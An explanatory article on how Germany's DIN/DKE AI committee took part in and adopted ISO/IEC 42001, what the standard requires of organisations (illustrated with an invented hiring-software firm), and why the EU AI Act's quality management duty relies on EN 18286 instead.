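# The German AI standards committee and the adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 in Germany

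## The German committee and the route from international text to German standard

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard that sets requirements for an artificial intelligence (AI) management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, processes and records an organisation uses to direct and check its work with AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023 for organisations of any size that provide or use products or services that include AI.

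Germany belonged to the committee that wrote the standard, and since August 2026 the text has also been a German standard, DIN EN ISO/IEC 42001. These are separate facts, because a country can sit on a committee without changing a given text and can adopt a text that others wrote.

### Three levels and the mirror committees

Standards bodies work at three levels. Internationally, IEC covers electrical and electronic engineering and ISO covers most other subjects. In Europe, CENELEC and CEN divide the field in the same way. At the national level, DIN (the German Institute for Standardization) represents Germany in ISO and CEN, and DKE (the German commission for electrical, electronic and information technology standards) represents it in IEC and CENELEC.

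AI does not fit neatly on either side of that line, so the bodies share committees. ISO and IEC share ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which wrote ISO/IEC 42001. CEN and CENELEC share CEN/CENELEC JTC 21 (JTC 21). DIN and DKE have a joint committee on artificial intelligence, NA 043-01-42 GA.

Höhndorf (2023), one of the joint committee's deputy chairs, explained in *KI-Standardisierung auf nationaler und internationaler Ebene* that international work ranks first among the levels of standardization. CEN and CENELEC promote the adoption of international standards and write their own only where no international one exists or where particular concerns justify it. This ranking is based on a World Trade Organization recommendation that regions and countries adopt international standards unchanged.

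National bodies, not companies, vote at ISO and CEN, each on behalf of its country. DIN calls this the national delegation principle. A mirror committee, which is a national committee that follows an international or European one, agrees the country's position before the vote and sends people to represent it. When ISO circulates a draft standard, its members have three months to respond. The German committee can publish a German-language version, on which anyone may comment for two months. It then discusses the comments and sends ISO one consolidated German view.

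Under the rules that DIN (2025) sets for its committees, the working committee issues the German comments, decides whether Germany accepts or rejects the finished standard, and picks the delegation. Each member needs an authorisation from an organisation and represents that organisation's opinion and interests. The "German position" is thus whatever the manufacturers, testing bodies, public authorities, researchers and consumer representatives on the committee can agree on. It is not a government position, though ministries can also send representatives.

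Delegates and experts then represent German views in international and European committees. According to Höhndorf, a delegate presents the agreed German opinion at a committee's plenary meetings, two or three times a year. An expert sits in one of the committee's working groups, which meet from several times a year to monthly, and contributes technical opinions that the national committee has mostly worked out beforehand. The working groups draft the text, so a country that wants to change a clause needs experts in them, because delegates become involved later.

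ISO's members are national bodies, so each country has one vote, regardless of how many experts it sends or how large its industry is. Höhndorf listed 36 participating members of SC 42 in May 2023, which gave Germany one vote in 36, the same as China or Luxembourg. A final draft passes if two thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative, so Germany could not pass or block a text alone.

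The rule does not apply in Europe, although Höhndorf's slides present it as a general principle. CEN and CENELEC weight votes by population, and DIN is one of the five CEN members with the greatest weight. A final European draft needs at least 71 percent of the weighted votes to pass. So Germany formally has more say over whether Europe adopts an international text than it had over the text itself.

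### The joint committee

DIN set up its AI committee in January 2018, within its larger standards committee for information technology, and converted it into a joint committee with DKE in 2021. Höhndorf gave its size as more than 100 experts in November 2022, and DIN's *Jahresbericht 2023*, the annual report of the information technology committee, lists 111 members for the AI committee. DIN's current rules recommend no more than 21 experts for a working committee and require larger committees to notify the level above.

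Tarek Besold chaired the joint committee in 2023, with four deputies: Peter Deussen, Lukas Höhndorf, Martin Meyer and Wei Wei. By the end of 2025, Deussen was chair and the other three were still deputies, according to DIN's *Jahresbericht 2025*. DIN gives no employer for Besold. It lists Deussen under Microsoft Deutschland in the entry for a cloud computing committee that Deussen also chairs. Höhndorf managed a programme on AI conformity assessment at the company IABG in 2023. These affiliations matter because members represent the organisations that authorise them. In its rules, DIN tries to limit the influence of these organisations by recommending that a chair and the deputies come from different interest groups, and by fixing the term at three years, with re-election possible.

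In 2024 the joint committee split up its work. DIN gives two reasons, the sheer number of projects and the differing interests of the experts who had joined. Four new working groups took over the discussion of all individual standards, while the joint committee kept the preparation of plenary meetings and the general debate on standards policy. The German groups copy the structure of SC 42:

| German working group | Head | SC 42 working group it mirrors | Meetings in 2025 |
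|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational standards and conformity | Wei Wei | WG 1, foundational standards | 11 |
| Data | Martin Saerbeck | WG 2, data | 8 |
| Trustworthiness | Lukas Höhndorf | WG 3, trustworthiness | 9 |
| Applications | Stefan Arntzen and Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug | WG 4, use cases and applications; WG 5, computational approaches | 7 |

The joint committee itself met eight times in 2025, seven times online and once in Berlin with a video link. Its working groups met 35 times between them, so most of the work has clearly moved down a level. (For 2023, before the split, DIN counts 16 meetings of the full committee in its text but lists only 12 dates.)

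The group on foundational standards and conformity, led by Wei Wei, is responsible for ISO/IEC 42001. The group has handled the German adoption but cannot have taken part in the drafting, because it was formed after ISO and IEC had published the standard. Any German contribution to the original text came through the older, undivided committee, of which Wei Wei was already a deputy chair.

### German influence on the text

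Germany's participation is well documented. DIN was a participating member of SC 42, and the joint committee mirrored all of SC 42's working groups. In May 2023 Germany also convened SC 42's liaison group with the international committee on IT security, and Sebastian Hallensleben, a German, chaired JTC 21. Neither post brought control of ISO/IEC 42001, which belonged to SC 42's working group on foundational standards, convened by Canada.

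The chapters on the joint committee in DIN's reports for 2023 and 2025 do not show whether Germany shaped any clause of ISO/IEC 42001. They name no German editor of the standard and mention no German comment that SC 42 accepted. They also do not record a German vote, which would at least show Germany's position. The foreword to the standard, reproduced in CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, attributes the text to SC 42 as a whole and names no editors or countries. The joint committee very probably commented on the drafts, since that is a mirror committee's purpose, but these documents do not connect any German comment to a sentence of the standard.

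There is some weak evidence against a leading German role in ISO/IEC 42001. DIN at least sometimes mentions German leadership where it exists. In the 2023 report, it notes that ISO/IEC TS 30168, an international specification for industrial devices on the internet of things, was being developed under German leadership. It makes no such remark about ISO/IEC 42001. The joint committee's chapter mentions the standard only among the projects the committee would continue in 2024. The list of seven documents published in the committee's field in 2023 omits it, which is a little odd because it came out in December 2023 and the list includes another standard from that month.

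What Germany wanted from AI standards in general is much better recorded, because DIN and DKE wrote it down twice at the federal government's request. DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) drew on some 300 experts and identified more than 70 needs for standards. Its five main recommendations covered:

- data models that let different companies' AI systems exchange data
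- a basic IT security standard for AI
- a quick initial check of whether an AI system could endanger rights or democratic values
- a national programme, "Trusted AI", for testing and certifying AI systems
- the study of use cases, to find out where standards are missing

The fourth comes closest to the subject of ISO/IEC 42001, but it concerns the AI systems themselves. DIN and DKE wanted reproducible tests for the systems' reliability, robustness, performance and functional safety, as a basis for certifying them. A management system standard covers the organisation around the system, so an organisation could meet every requirement without anyone having run the tests that the roadmap called for.

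The second roadmap, DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence 2nd Edition* (2022), involved more than 570 experts. The top recommendation of its six was that Germany "develop, validate, and standardize" a conformity assessment and certification programme for trustworthy AI systems across all sectors. In a flyer on the roadmap, DIN said it also wanted a general AI quality standard on which particular industries could build their own tests. The roadmap also covered organisations under the heading of sociotechnical systems, which included human-machine interaction, working conditions and the structures and processes of businesses. The recommendation closest to that theme was to treat humans as part of the system throughout the AI life cycle, and it did not call for a management system.

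The second roadmap could not have influenced the design of ISO/IEC 42001 much either. DIN and DKE published it in December 2022, and by May 2023 the standard was already a draft international standard, the stage at which national bodies vote. The roadmap's effect is easier to see on ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. DIN's progress report, *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der zweiten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (April 2024), assigned the certification recommendation to the joint committee and to that standard. Part of the German wish for certification was thus assigned to the ISO/IEC 42001 family, though for certifying organisations rather than AI systems. DIN also reported that work on the roadmap had brought 63 new AI specialists into standards committees. This strengthens German participation from then on, but most likely came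 too late to affect the 2023 text of ISO/IEC 42001.

### From DIN ISO/IEC to DIN EN ISO/IEC

Adoption began, at least on paper, before the international standard was finished. In May 2023 Höhndorf listed the draft European standard, prEN ISO/IEC 42001, among JTC 21's current projects. ISO and IEC published the international text that December, but no European or German edition followed for more than two years.

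Members of ISO and IEC have no duty to adopt what the two bodies publish. In Germany the mirror committee decides, and it chose to adopt ISO/IEC 42001. DIN's *Information technology*, the entry for the German project, lists a starting date of 10 February 2025. DIN's publishing house issued a draft for comment on 19 September 2025. DIN Media's *Information technology* (2025) describes a 124-page document in German and English, numbered DIN ISO/IEC 42001. DIN (2025) assigned this draft in its catalogue to Wei Wei's working group and to SC 42, but to no European committee, so at this point Germany was preparing a purely national adoption of an international standard.

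DIN's *Informationstechnik*, the entry for the European project, gives the project's start date as 4 September 2025, fifteen days before the German draft came out. It is unclear how that date fits with Höhndorf's listing of 2023. An earlier project may have lapsed, but DIN gives no explanation. CEN submitted the text to its members on 20 November 2025, and DIN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* (2025) lists the public enquiry as open until 12 February 2026.

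CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) is dated 18 March 2026, just under five weeks after the enquiry closed. According to DIN, a European working group can either publish after the enquiry or draw up a final draft, which then goes to a two-month formal vote. Five weeks is too short for such a vote, so CEN presumably published directly after the enquiry, which would suggest that the enquiry produced no objection serious enough to reopen the text. The German edition came out in August 2026. DIN's entry for it (2026) lists Wei Wei's working group, JTC 21's working group on operational aspects, and SC 42's working group on foundational standards as the three responsible groups.

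The number gained the letters "EN" between the draft and the final edition. As DEKRA's *Standard designations* explains, "DIN ISO/IEC" marks the unchanged German adoption of an international standard, whereas "DIN EN ISO/IEC" marks an international standard that was first adopted as a European one. The project entry gives no reason for the change, but DIN's rules make the reason fairly plain. DIN can choose whether to adopt an international standard, but it must adopt every European standard and publishes each as a DIN EN standard. Once CEN had taken up ISO/IEC 42001, the German adoption was therefore no longer voluntary, and its number changed to DIN EN ISO/IEC 42001.

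DIN could in theory have kept a separate DIN ISO/IEC edition as well. Norway's standards body, Standard Norge, notes in *NS-EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) that several national editions of one standard may exist side by side with identical content. Users would then have had two German numbers for the same requirements.

The German edition appeared 32 months after the international publication. Anyone content to work from the English text did not have to wait for it.

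### What identical adoption changes

DIN and CEN both used identical adoption, which means publishing an international standard as a European or national one without changing its requirements. The German title refers to the source, ISO/IEC 42001:2023, and CEN's draft reproduced the ISO title page and the contents, clause numbers and scope of the 2023 edition.

The most practical change is that German organisations now have an official German version and no longer need to rely on the English original or their own translations. DIN also adds a national foreword to every European standard it publishes, and the bilingual draft already included one (DIN, 2025).

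The text is also now part of the German collection of standards. It is a national standard in other CEN countries too, and CEN's entry links to British, Dutch, Irish, Swedish and Spanish editions. DIN, like every CEN member, must withdraw any national standard that conflicts with a European one. This seems to have had little effect so far, since DIN's entry for the new edition does not mention a German standard that had to be withdrawn. The more lasting consequence is that if Wei Wei's group came to dislike a clause, it could not amend the German edition by itself. It would have to seek a revision at the European or international level, where Germany is one of many voters.

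The scope clause in the European draft matches the ISO original and refers only to "applicable requirements". CEN's catalogue summary says the standard helps organisations "meet applicable regulatory requirements", but the summary is not part of the standard, so the word "regulatory" is not evidence that Europe tied the standard to a law.

Using the standard also remains voluntary. DIN, as a publisher, has to adopt the text, but its publication does not oblige any German company to follow it. The "EN" in the standard's number does not give it a role in EU law either. The catalogue of Estonia's standards body lists "None" under related EU directives or regulations (EVS, 2026). JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for the quality management duty in the EU's AI Act, and DIN has assigned the German edition of that standard to Wei Wei's working group as well (DIN, 2026).

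## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires of an organisation

An AI management system consists of policies, processes and records that all concern the organisation. ISO (2023) explains that ISO/IEC 42001 offers a way of managing AI risks across an organisation and does not cover the details of specific AI applications.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no accuracy or safety threshold for a model, whereas a technical standard for a product might specify how to measure a model's error rate and the highest rate allowed. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring the risks of AI systems, notes that the standard also has no list of technical failure types and no way to score how exposed a particular system is. An organisation has to decide for itself what level of error it accepts, write that down and check its systems against it.

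The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024) reproduces the international text without deviations. The German edition is also an identical adoption, so it has the same requirements. These requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, after the scope, references and definitions.

This example shows what the standard's requirements involve for an invented German firm with 200 employees that sells employers software for ranking job applicants. All the firm's figures and decisions are also invented.

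### Context and leadership (clauses 4 and 5)

Clause 4 requires an organisation to determine what affects its AI work, such as laws, contracts and competitors, and whether climate change is relevant. The organisation must also identify the interested parties and decide which of their requirements the management system will address.

The organisation must then determine its role towards each AI system, for example as producer, provider, customer or partner. In *ISO 42001*, written for the certification body Schellman, Gierl (2026) says that other ISO frameworks do not have this requirement. The role can determine which requirements and controls apply, and to what extent.

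The example firm is both producer and provider. The employers who buy its software are customers, and the applicants are "AI subjects". The firm's external issues include the EU's AI Act, which has its own quality management duty in Article 17. In *KI im Unternehmen einsetzen*, the German consultant Kilvinger (2025) lists the selection of applicants among the Act's high-risk uses.

The firm documents its scope as "the development, sale, hosting and support of the ranking software". This leaves out a chatbot that its marketing staff use, so the firm's certificate would not cover the chatbot. A scope may cover just part of a company, so anyone who sees a certificate should read the scope first.

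Clause 5 requires top management to issue an AI policy, provide resources and assign responsibilities. The policy must commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and to continually improving its AI management system. The assigned responsibilities must include ensuring conformity with the standard and reporting to top management on how the system performs. At the example firm, the managing director signs the policy and gives both tasks to the head of quality.

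### Assessing and treating risks (clause 6)

Clause 6 contains much of what is specific to AI. The organisation first sets risk criteria, which separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It then defines an assessment process that produces consistent, valid and comparable results when someone repeats it. For the risks it identifies, the organisation has to:

- assess the possible consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies
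- assess how likely they realistically are, where that is applicable
- determine the level of risk
- compare the result with its criteria and decide which risks to treat first

The example firm's model learned from the past decisions of employers who rarely hired people with a career gap. The software may therefore rank such people too low, which would especially harm parents and people who have been ill. Applicants would miss out on interviews, employers could face discrimination claims, and the firm could lose customers. The firm accepts the risk only if applicants with a career gap reach the top 20 at least 90 percent as often as equally qualified applicants without one. In a test they reach it only 70 percent as often, so the risk is unacceptable.

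The organisation then decides how to treat the risk and which controls it needs. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk. The organisation compares its chosen controls with those in Annex A to check that it has not missed any. It then writes a treatment plan, and the designated managers must approve both the plan and the remaining risk.

The firm removes employment dates from the model's inputs, retrains the model and decides to test every new version for the effect of career gaps before release. The retrained model reaches 93 percent. Management accepts the remaining difference and signs the plan.

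Clause 6 also requires the organisation to set AI objectives, measurable where practicable, and to give each one a responsible person and a completion date. The firm could aim to keep that figure above 90 percent in every version it releases this year.

### Assessing impacts on people and society

An impact assessment starts from the people a system affects, not from the organisation's objectives. The organisation must determine how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. It must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of ISO/IEC 42001 with two other frameworks, describes the assessment as required for systems with a high potential impact. The clause does not limit the requirement to those systems, though the guidance in Annex B lets the organisation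 define when to carry out an assessment.

The example firm might write in its assessment that the software affects applicants' chances in life, since a low rank can keep someone from getting a job. The intended use is for recruiters to read all applications in ranked order. A foreseeable misuse is that a busy employer rejects everyone below rank 50 without reading their applications. If many employers in one industry buy the software, a single error could also lead all of them to reject the same people. One benefit is that applicants get an answer sooner. The firm records the misuse as a new risk and changes the software so that recruiters can no longer reject unopened applications in bulk.

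The firm does not have to show applicants any of this. An organisation can share the result with interested parties "where appropriate", and it decides which parties are relevant.

Many firms will know impact assessments from data protection law. The data protection specialist Davies, in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, expects organisations to benefit from combining the AI system impact assessment with their data protection impact assessments. DIN's draft used the term *KI-System-Folgenabschätzung*, which is close to the data protection term *Datenschutz-Folgenabschätzung*. ISO (2025) published a separate standard with more detailed guidance, ISO/IEC 42005, in May 2025.

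### The statement of applicability and the annexes

In the statement of applicability, an organisation lists every control it considers necessary and justifies including or excluding each control. It can exclude a control, for example, because the risk assessment shows no need for it or because no law or other outside requirement demands it. A company that only uses purchased AI could probably exclude many of the controls on development, while the example firm could hardly exclude any of them. Organisations can also add their own controls.

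Annex A contains 38 controls in nine groups:

| Group | Subject | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 | AI policies | 3 |
| A.3 | Responsibilities and the reporting of concerns | 2 |
| A.4 | Resources: data, tools, computing and people | 5 |
| A.5 | Impact assessment | 4 |
| A.6 | The life cycle of AI systems, from design to event logs | 9 |
| A.7 | Data: acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation | 5 |
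| A.8 | Information for users and other interested parties | 4 |
| A.9 | Responsible use | 3 |
| A.10 | Suppliers, customers and other third parties | 3 |

For three of these controls, the example firm's entries and the evidence behind them could look like this:

| Control | What the firm does | What an auditor would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation (A.6.2.4) | Tests each version for the effect of career gaps | A test plan with a pass mark that predates the test, the results, the release approval |
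| Data quality (A.7.4) | Sets minimum requirements for the hiring data it trains on | The written requirements and the check of the current training data against them |
| External reporting (A.8.3) | Runs an online form for reporting unfair rankings | The form, the log of reports and the firm's responses |

Annexes A and B are normative, meaning they belong to the binding part of the standard, but an organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It must compare its own controls with Annex A and justify its choices. Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control. The organisation must consider this guidance but may change or replace it without justifying this in the statement of applicability.

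Annexes C and D are informative, so they impose no requirements. Annex C lists 11 possible objectives, such as fairness and safety, and seven sources of risk, such as the level of automation. Annex D covers the use of an AI management system in different sectors and alongside other management system standards.

### Running, checking and correcting the system (clauses 7 to 10)

Clause 7 covers support. An organisation must provide resources, make sure people whose work affects its AI performance are competent, and keep evidence of that competence. Staff must know the AI policy. The organisation must also decide what to communicate and to whom, and control its documents so that people can find the right version. An auditor could ask the example firm how the developer who runs the career-gap test learned to do it.

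Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out its plans. It must repeat its risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when someone proposes significant changes, and verify that its risk treatments work. It must also control relevant products and services from outside, which for the example firm would include a language model bought from another company.

Clause 9 requires the organisation to evaluate how well its AI management system performs, but lets it decide what to measure, how and when. The organisation must run internal audits with impartial auditors. Top management must review the system at planned intervals, considering audit results, trends in failures and changes in what interested parties expect.

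Clause 10 covers improvement and nonconformities, which are failures to fulfil a requirement, including one the organisation has set for itself. Suppose the example firm's developers release an update in a hurry and skip the career-gap test. Two months later, a recruiter uses the online form to report that people returning from parental leave no longer appear at the top of the lists. The firm runs the test and gets 78 percent.

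The firm restores the previous version and tells the affected employers, so that they can look at the applications again. It then has to find the cause, and discovers that the release tool accepted an empty field for the test result. It searches for similar cases and finds two older versions with missing tests. The firm changes the tool to block any version without a test result, and after the next few releases it checks that the block works. It keeps records of the failure, the actions and their results.

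### What ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001 already cover

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same basic structure as ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, and ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security. The three share clause numbers and titles, core terms and much of their text. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, describes ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 as following a common template, with neither derived from the other.

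A firm certified to either standard therefore already controls its documents, keeps records of competence, runs internal audits and management reviews, and follows up on failures. It can extend these routines to AI. Kilvinger recommends a single integrated system because separate systems lead to duplicate work and unclear responsibilities, though Kilvinger's company sells software for integrated systems.

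ISO/IEC 27001 gives a firm a bigger head start than ISO 9001 because it also requires a risk treatment process and a statement of applicability, which ISO 9001 does not. If the example firm is certified to ISO/IEC 27001, it already has a method for rating risks and a format for justifying controls. But its existing risk list will cover threats to information, such as theft of applicants' data, and not unfair rankings. The impact assessment and most of the Annex A controls would be new.

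Opinions differ on how much work remains. According to *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024), a firm can build an AI management system on an information security system with minimal effort, but Davies expects organisations to need "a lot of legwork" for an effective AI governance programme. The lower estimate is plausible for the shared clauses, but the example firm's information security system does not include a test for career gaps.

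ISO (2026) launched a new edition of ISO 9001 on 16 September 2026, which should not change the overlap with ISO/IEC 42001 much. *Revision of ISO 9001 progressing to final stage*, written by the certification company DNV before the new edition came out, describes targeted updates within clauses 4 to 10, including separate clauses for risks and opportunities. Firms with a combined system will have to update the quality part, and Global ACI, an international accreditation organisation, has published a timeline for the move from the 2015 edition.

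### Good process, poor system

The main criticism of ISO/IEC 42001 is that a firm can meet its requirements and still ship a poor system. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a certificate confirms that an organisation has a documented, audited process for identifying and treating AI risks, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI that controls physical systems and proposes adding a separate technical diagnosis to the audit findings.

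This could happen at the example firm. If the firm had set its criterion at 65 percent instead of 90, the original model would have passed, and the firm would have had a test, a record and a signature as evidence. The firm also wouldn't have run the test that the model failed if nobody had thought of career gaps.

Audits, monitoring and correction should expose such failures over time. A poor system tends to lead to complaints, missed targets and repeated corrections, which the firm must follow up. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that certificates typically run for three years with an audit every year, so outsiders also check the records regularly. The policy must also commit the firm to meeting applicable requirements, so the firm cannot ignore discrimination law just because the standard contains no figure.

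This is a fair answer for failures that somebody measures or reports, such as the skipped test. It is weaker for other failures, because the firm chooses what to monitor and rejected applicants rarely learn how the software ranked them. Correction also comes too late for people who missed out on an interview. It is hard to tell how often audits catch poor systems. *LAAF* calls even the evidence on adoption thin, since accredited certification began only in 2024–2025.

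An employer who wants to know whether the rankings are fair therefore needs an assessment of the software itself. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) uses the AI Assessment Catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, a detailed questionnaire that assessors use to examine an AI system step by step. The example firm could use it to choose the tests and criteria that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open.

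Davies complains, more practically, that the standard is light on detail and will disappoint organisations looking for a complete template. SC 42 plans to provide some help in ISO/IEC 42003, which will give guidance on implementing ISO/IEC 42001 and cover the competencies of people who work on AI management systems. DIN gives 11 March 2025 as the project's start and has assigned it to Wei Wei's working group. In June 2026 ISO still listed it at stage 20.00, the stage for newly registered projects, which comes before the first committee draft. For now, firms setting up a system have to rely on Annex B.

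## Why the standard does not by itself meet the AI Act's quality management duty

An organisation can comply fully with ISO/IEC 42001 and still lack the quality management system that Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires. That system must cover, among other things, certain duties towards authorities, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets no rules for these. The European Commission has also given EN 18286, not ISO/IEC 42001, the legal status that lets a firm rely on a standard as proof of compliance.

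### Who has the duty, and from when

The duty falls on providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. The provider doesn't have to supply the system to anyone else. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft of EN 18286, gives an in-house system for internal use as an example of putting AI into service.

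High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. EVS's *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026) lists hiring as a key example, alongside critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The example firm's ranking software is therefore high-risk, and the quality management duty applies to the firm.

Article 17 has 13 elements, which adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, summarises along these lines:

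- a strategy for complying with the Act, including conformity assessment and changes to the system
- procedures for designing the system and verifying the design
- procedures for development, quality control and quality assurance
- tests before, during and after development, and their frequency
- the technical standards the provider applies, and its alternatives where they do not cover a requirement fully
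- data management, from acquisition to retention
- the risk management system that Article 9 requires
- monitoring of the system once it is on the market
- reporting of serious incidents
- communication with authorities, customers and others
- record-keeping
- resources, including security of supply
- an accountability framework for management and staff

A provider may scale these measures to its size, as long as they remain rigorous enough to ensure compliance. Firms that already run a quality management system under another EU product law, such as medical device makers, can add these measures to it.

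The Act's rules were originally all due to apply by 2 August 2027, according to the text of the 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and its recitals mention delays in preparing standards. For the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *EN 18286* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a webinar for the British standards body BSI. For AI in products that fall under other EU safety laws, the webinar gives a start date of 2 August 2028, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports the same month. In December 2026, therefore, no provider has to comply with Article 17 yet, and the example firm has about a year left.

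### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act describes the required results and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards made at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it reviews each finished standard and, if the review is positive, decides to publish the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Publication creates a presumption of conformity, which means that anyone who meets the standard is legally presumed to meet the duties it covers. A provider may comply in another way but must then justify its measures itself.

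Article 40 of the AI Act provides for this presumption of conformity, which does not depend on the letters "EN" in a standard's number. Those letters show only that CEN or CENELEC adopted the text, which either body can do without a request from the Commission. An international standard can become a harmonised standard through adoption or adaptation by European bodies in response to such a request, but EN ISO/IEC 42001 was not adopted in this way.

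For three months in 2026, EN 18286 was a finished European standard, written for the AI Act at the Commission's request, but it gave nobody a presumption of conformity. The formal vote closed on 11 June, when iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still listed the standard as "Not Harmonized". CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) announced the approval and expected the citation "later in 2026". According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission had published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

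The presumption lasts only while the reference stays in the Official Journal. It is also a little unclear whether the presumption covers Article 17. The European Commission's revised request for standards describes Article 40 as creating a presumption for Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for AI systems themselves. CEN-CENELEC nevertheless listed all 13 elements of Article 17 in the draft of EN 18286, in a table of legal requirements for which citation would confer a presumption. The Commission has since cited the final standard, so it presumably accepts EN 18286 as a way of meeting the duty. A provider that expects a dispute should still check which articles the citing decision covers.

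### Why Europe wrote a second standard

In January 2024, the law firm DLA Piper predicted in *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* that CEN and CENELEC would adopt ISO/IEC 42001 and that it would "therefore gain the status of a harmonised European standard". CEN and CENELEC did adopt it in March 2026, but adoption alone does not give a standard that status. DLA Piper also noted, later in the same text, that the presumption of conformity depends on publication in the Official Journal.

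In May 2023, while ISO/IEC 42001 was still a draft, the European Commission requested a rather different standard. The annexes to its request, *Anhänge des Durchführungsbeschlusses der Kommission über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), describe a quality management system for providers that would ensure, among other things, that an AI system continuously meets the requirements on data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. ISO/IEC 42001 does not tie an organisation to a fixed set of product requirements like this. The Commission also told CEN and CENELEC to take international standards work into account, so it had not ruled out the use of ISO/IEC 42001.

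The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act, indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the Act's final text, according to adamleonsmith. This account is secondhand and cites no document, and the 2023 annexes do not mention ISO/IEC 42001. But the account is consistent with what the Commission had asked for and with what JTC 21 did next. A proposal for a new standard won approval in October 2024, and the draft of EN 18286 was open for public enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026.

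CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented the standard on 30 July as the first in support of the AI Act. EN ISO/IEC 42001 had been available for four months by then, so CEN and CENELEC evidently do not count it as such a standard. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* describes EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard for the quality management of high-risk AI and dates the Commission's announcement of its citation to 19 October 2026. As of that date, the Commission had cited EN 18286 but not ISO/IEC 42001.

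Estonia and Britain have published national editions of EN 18286, and DIN's catalogue for 2026 includes a German one. A German provider doesn't need the DIN edition to benefit from the presumption of conformity, because the Commission cited the standard by its European number.

### How the two standards differ

According to Naderi and colleagues, ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation governs its AI, while EN 18286 covers whether each AI system in a defined set complies with the Act throughout its life. "Quality" in EN 18286 therefore means compliance with legal requirements, not customer satisfaction. The details below come from the October 2025 draft, and the final text differs in places.

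Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation sets its own risk criteria and identifies risks that affect its own AI objectives, though it also considers effects on people. In EN 18286, risk is the probability and severity of harm, and harm means injury to health, interference with fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment. The severity of a risk to fundamental rights depends on factors such as the number of people affected, whether the harm is reversible, and whether it falls on minors. EN 18286 leaves the method for managing these risks to another standard in preparation, prEN 18228, and the draft offers a presumption of conformity for this element only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9.

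EN 18286 also leaves less to the organisation than ISO/IEC 42001 does. adamleonsmith explains that a standard for Article 17 cannot let providers select controls from a list, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. EN 18286 therefore has fixed requirements, but providers have some freedom in how they meet them. They can use cited harmonised standards. They can also use other standards or their own technical solutions, but must document and justify these with objective evidence. Providers also still set the pass marks for their tests. EN 18286 gives no figure for acceptable unfairness, so the example firm's 90 percent appears in neither standard.

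The contrast is sharper for a provider's duties after release and towards the authorities:

| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 (2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance strategy | A general commitment to meet applicable requirements | A written strategy covering each essential requirement of the Act |
| Monitoring after sale | The organisation decides what to measure, how and when | Active monitoring of every system until it is no longer in use, drawing on feedback from affected people |
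| Serious incidents | No deadline for telling an authority | A report within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases |
| Contact with authorities | The organisation decides what to communicate and to whom | Set procedures, documents on reasoned request, and notice of nonconformities and recalls |
| Documentation | Records that the organisation and its auditors need | The same, plus a technical file and instructions for use for each system |

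Some of the Annex A controls in ISO/IEC 42001 deal with informing interested parties, and a careful organisation could use them to plan for serious incident reporting and contact with authorities. Naderi and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the gap when they find nothing in the standard that corresponds to either. But an organisation could also satisfy the standard without identifying the authority responsible for its product.

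### What a certified firm can reuse

An annex to the draft of EN 18286 maps the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. The clauses on scope, documented information, management responsibility, planning, support, performance evaluation and improvement all have counterparts. The rules on documenting nonconformities are identical, and the draft adapts those on quality policy and objectives to use legal criteria. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap in these areas as high, and BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) recommends the mapping to firms that already use ISO/IEC 42001.

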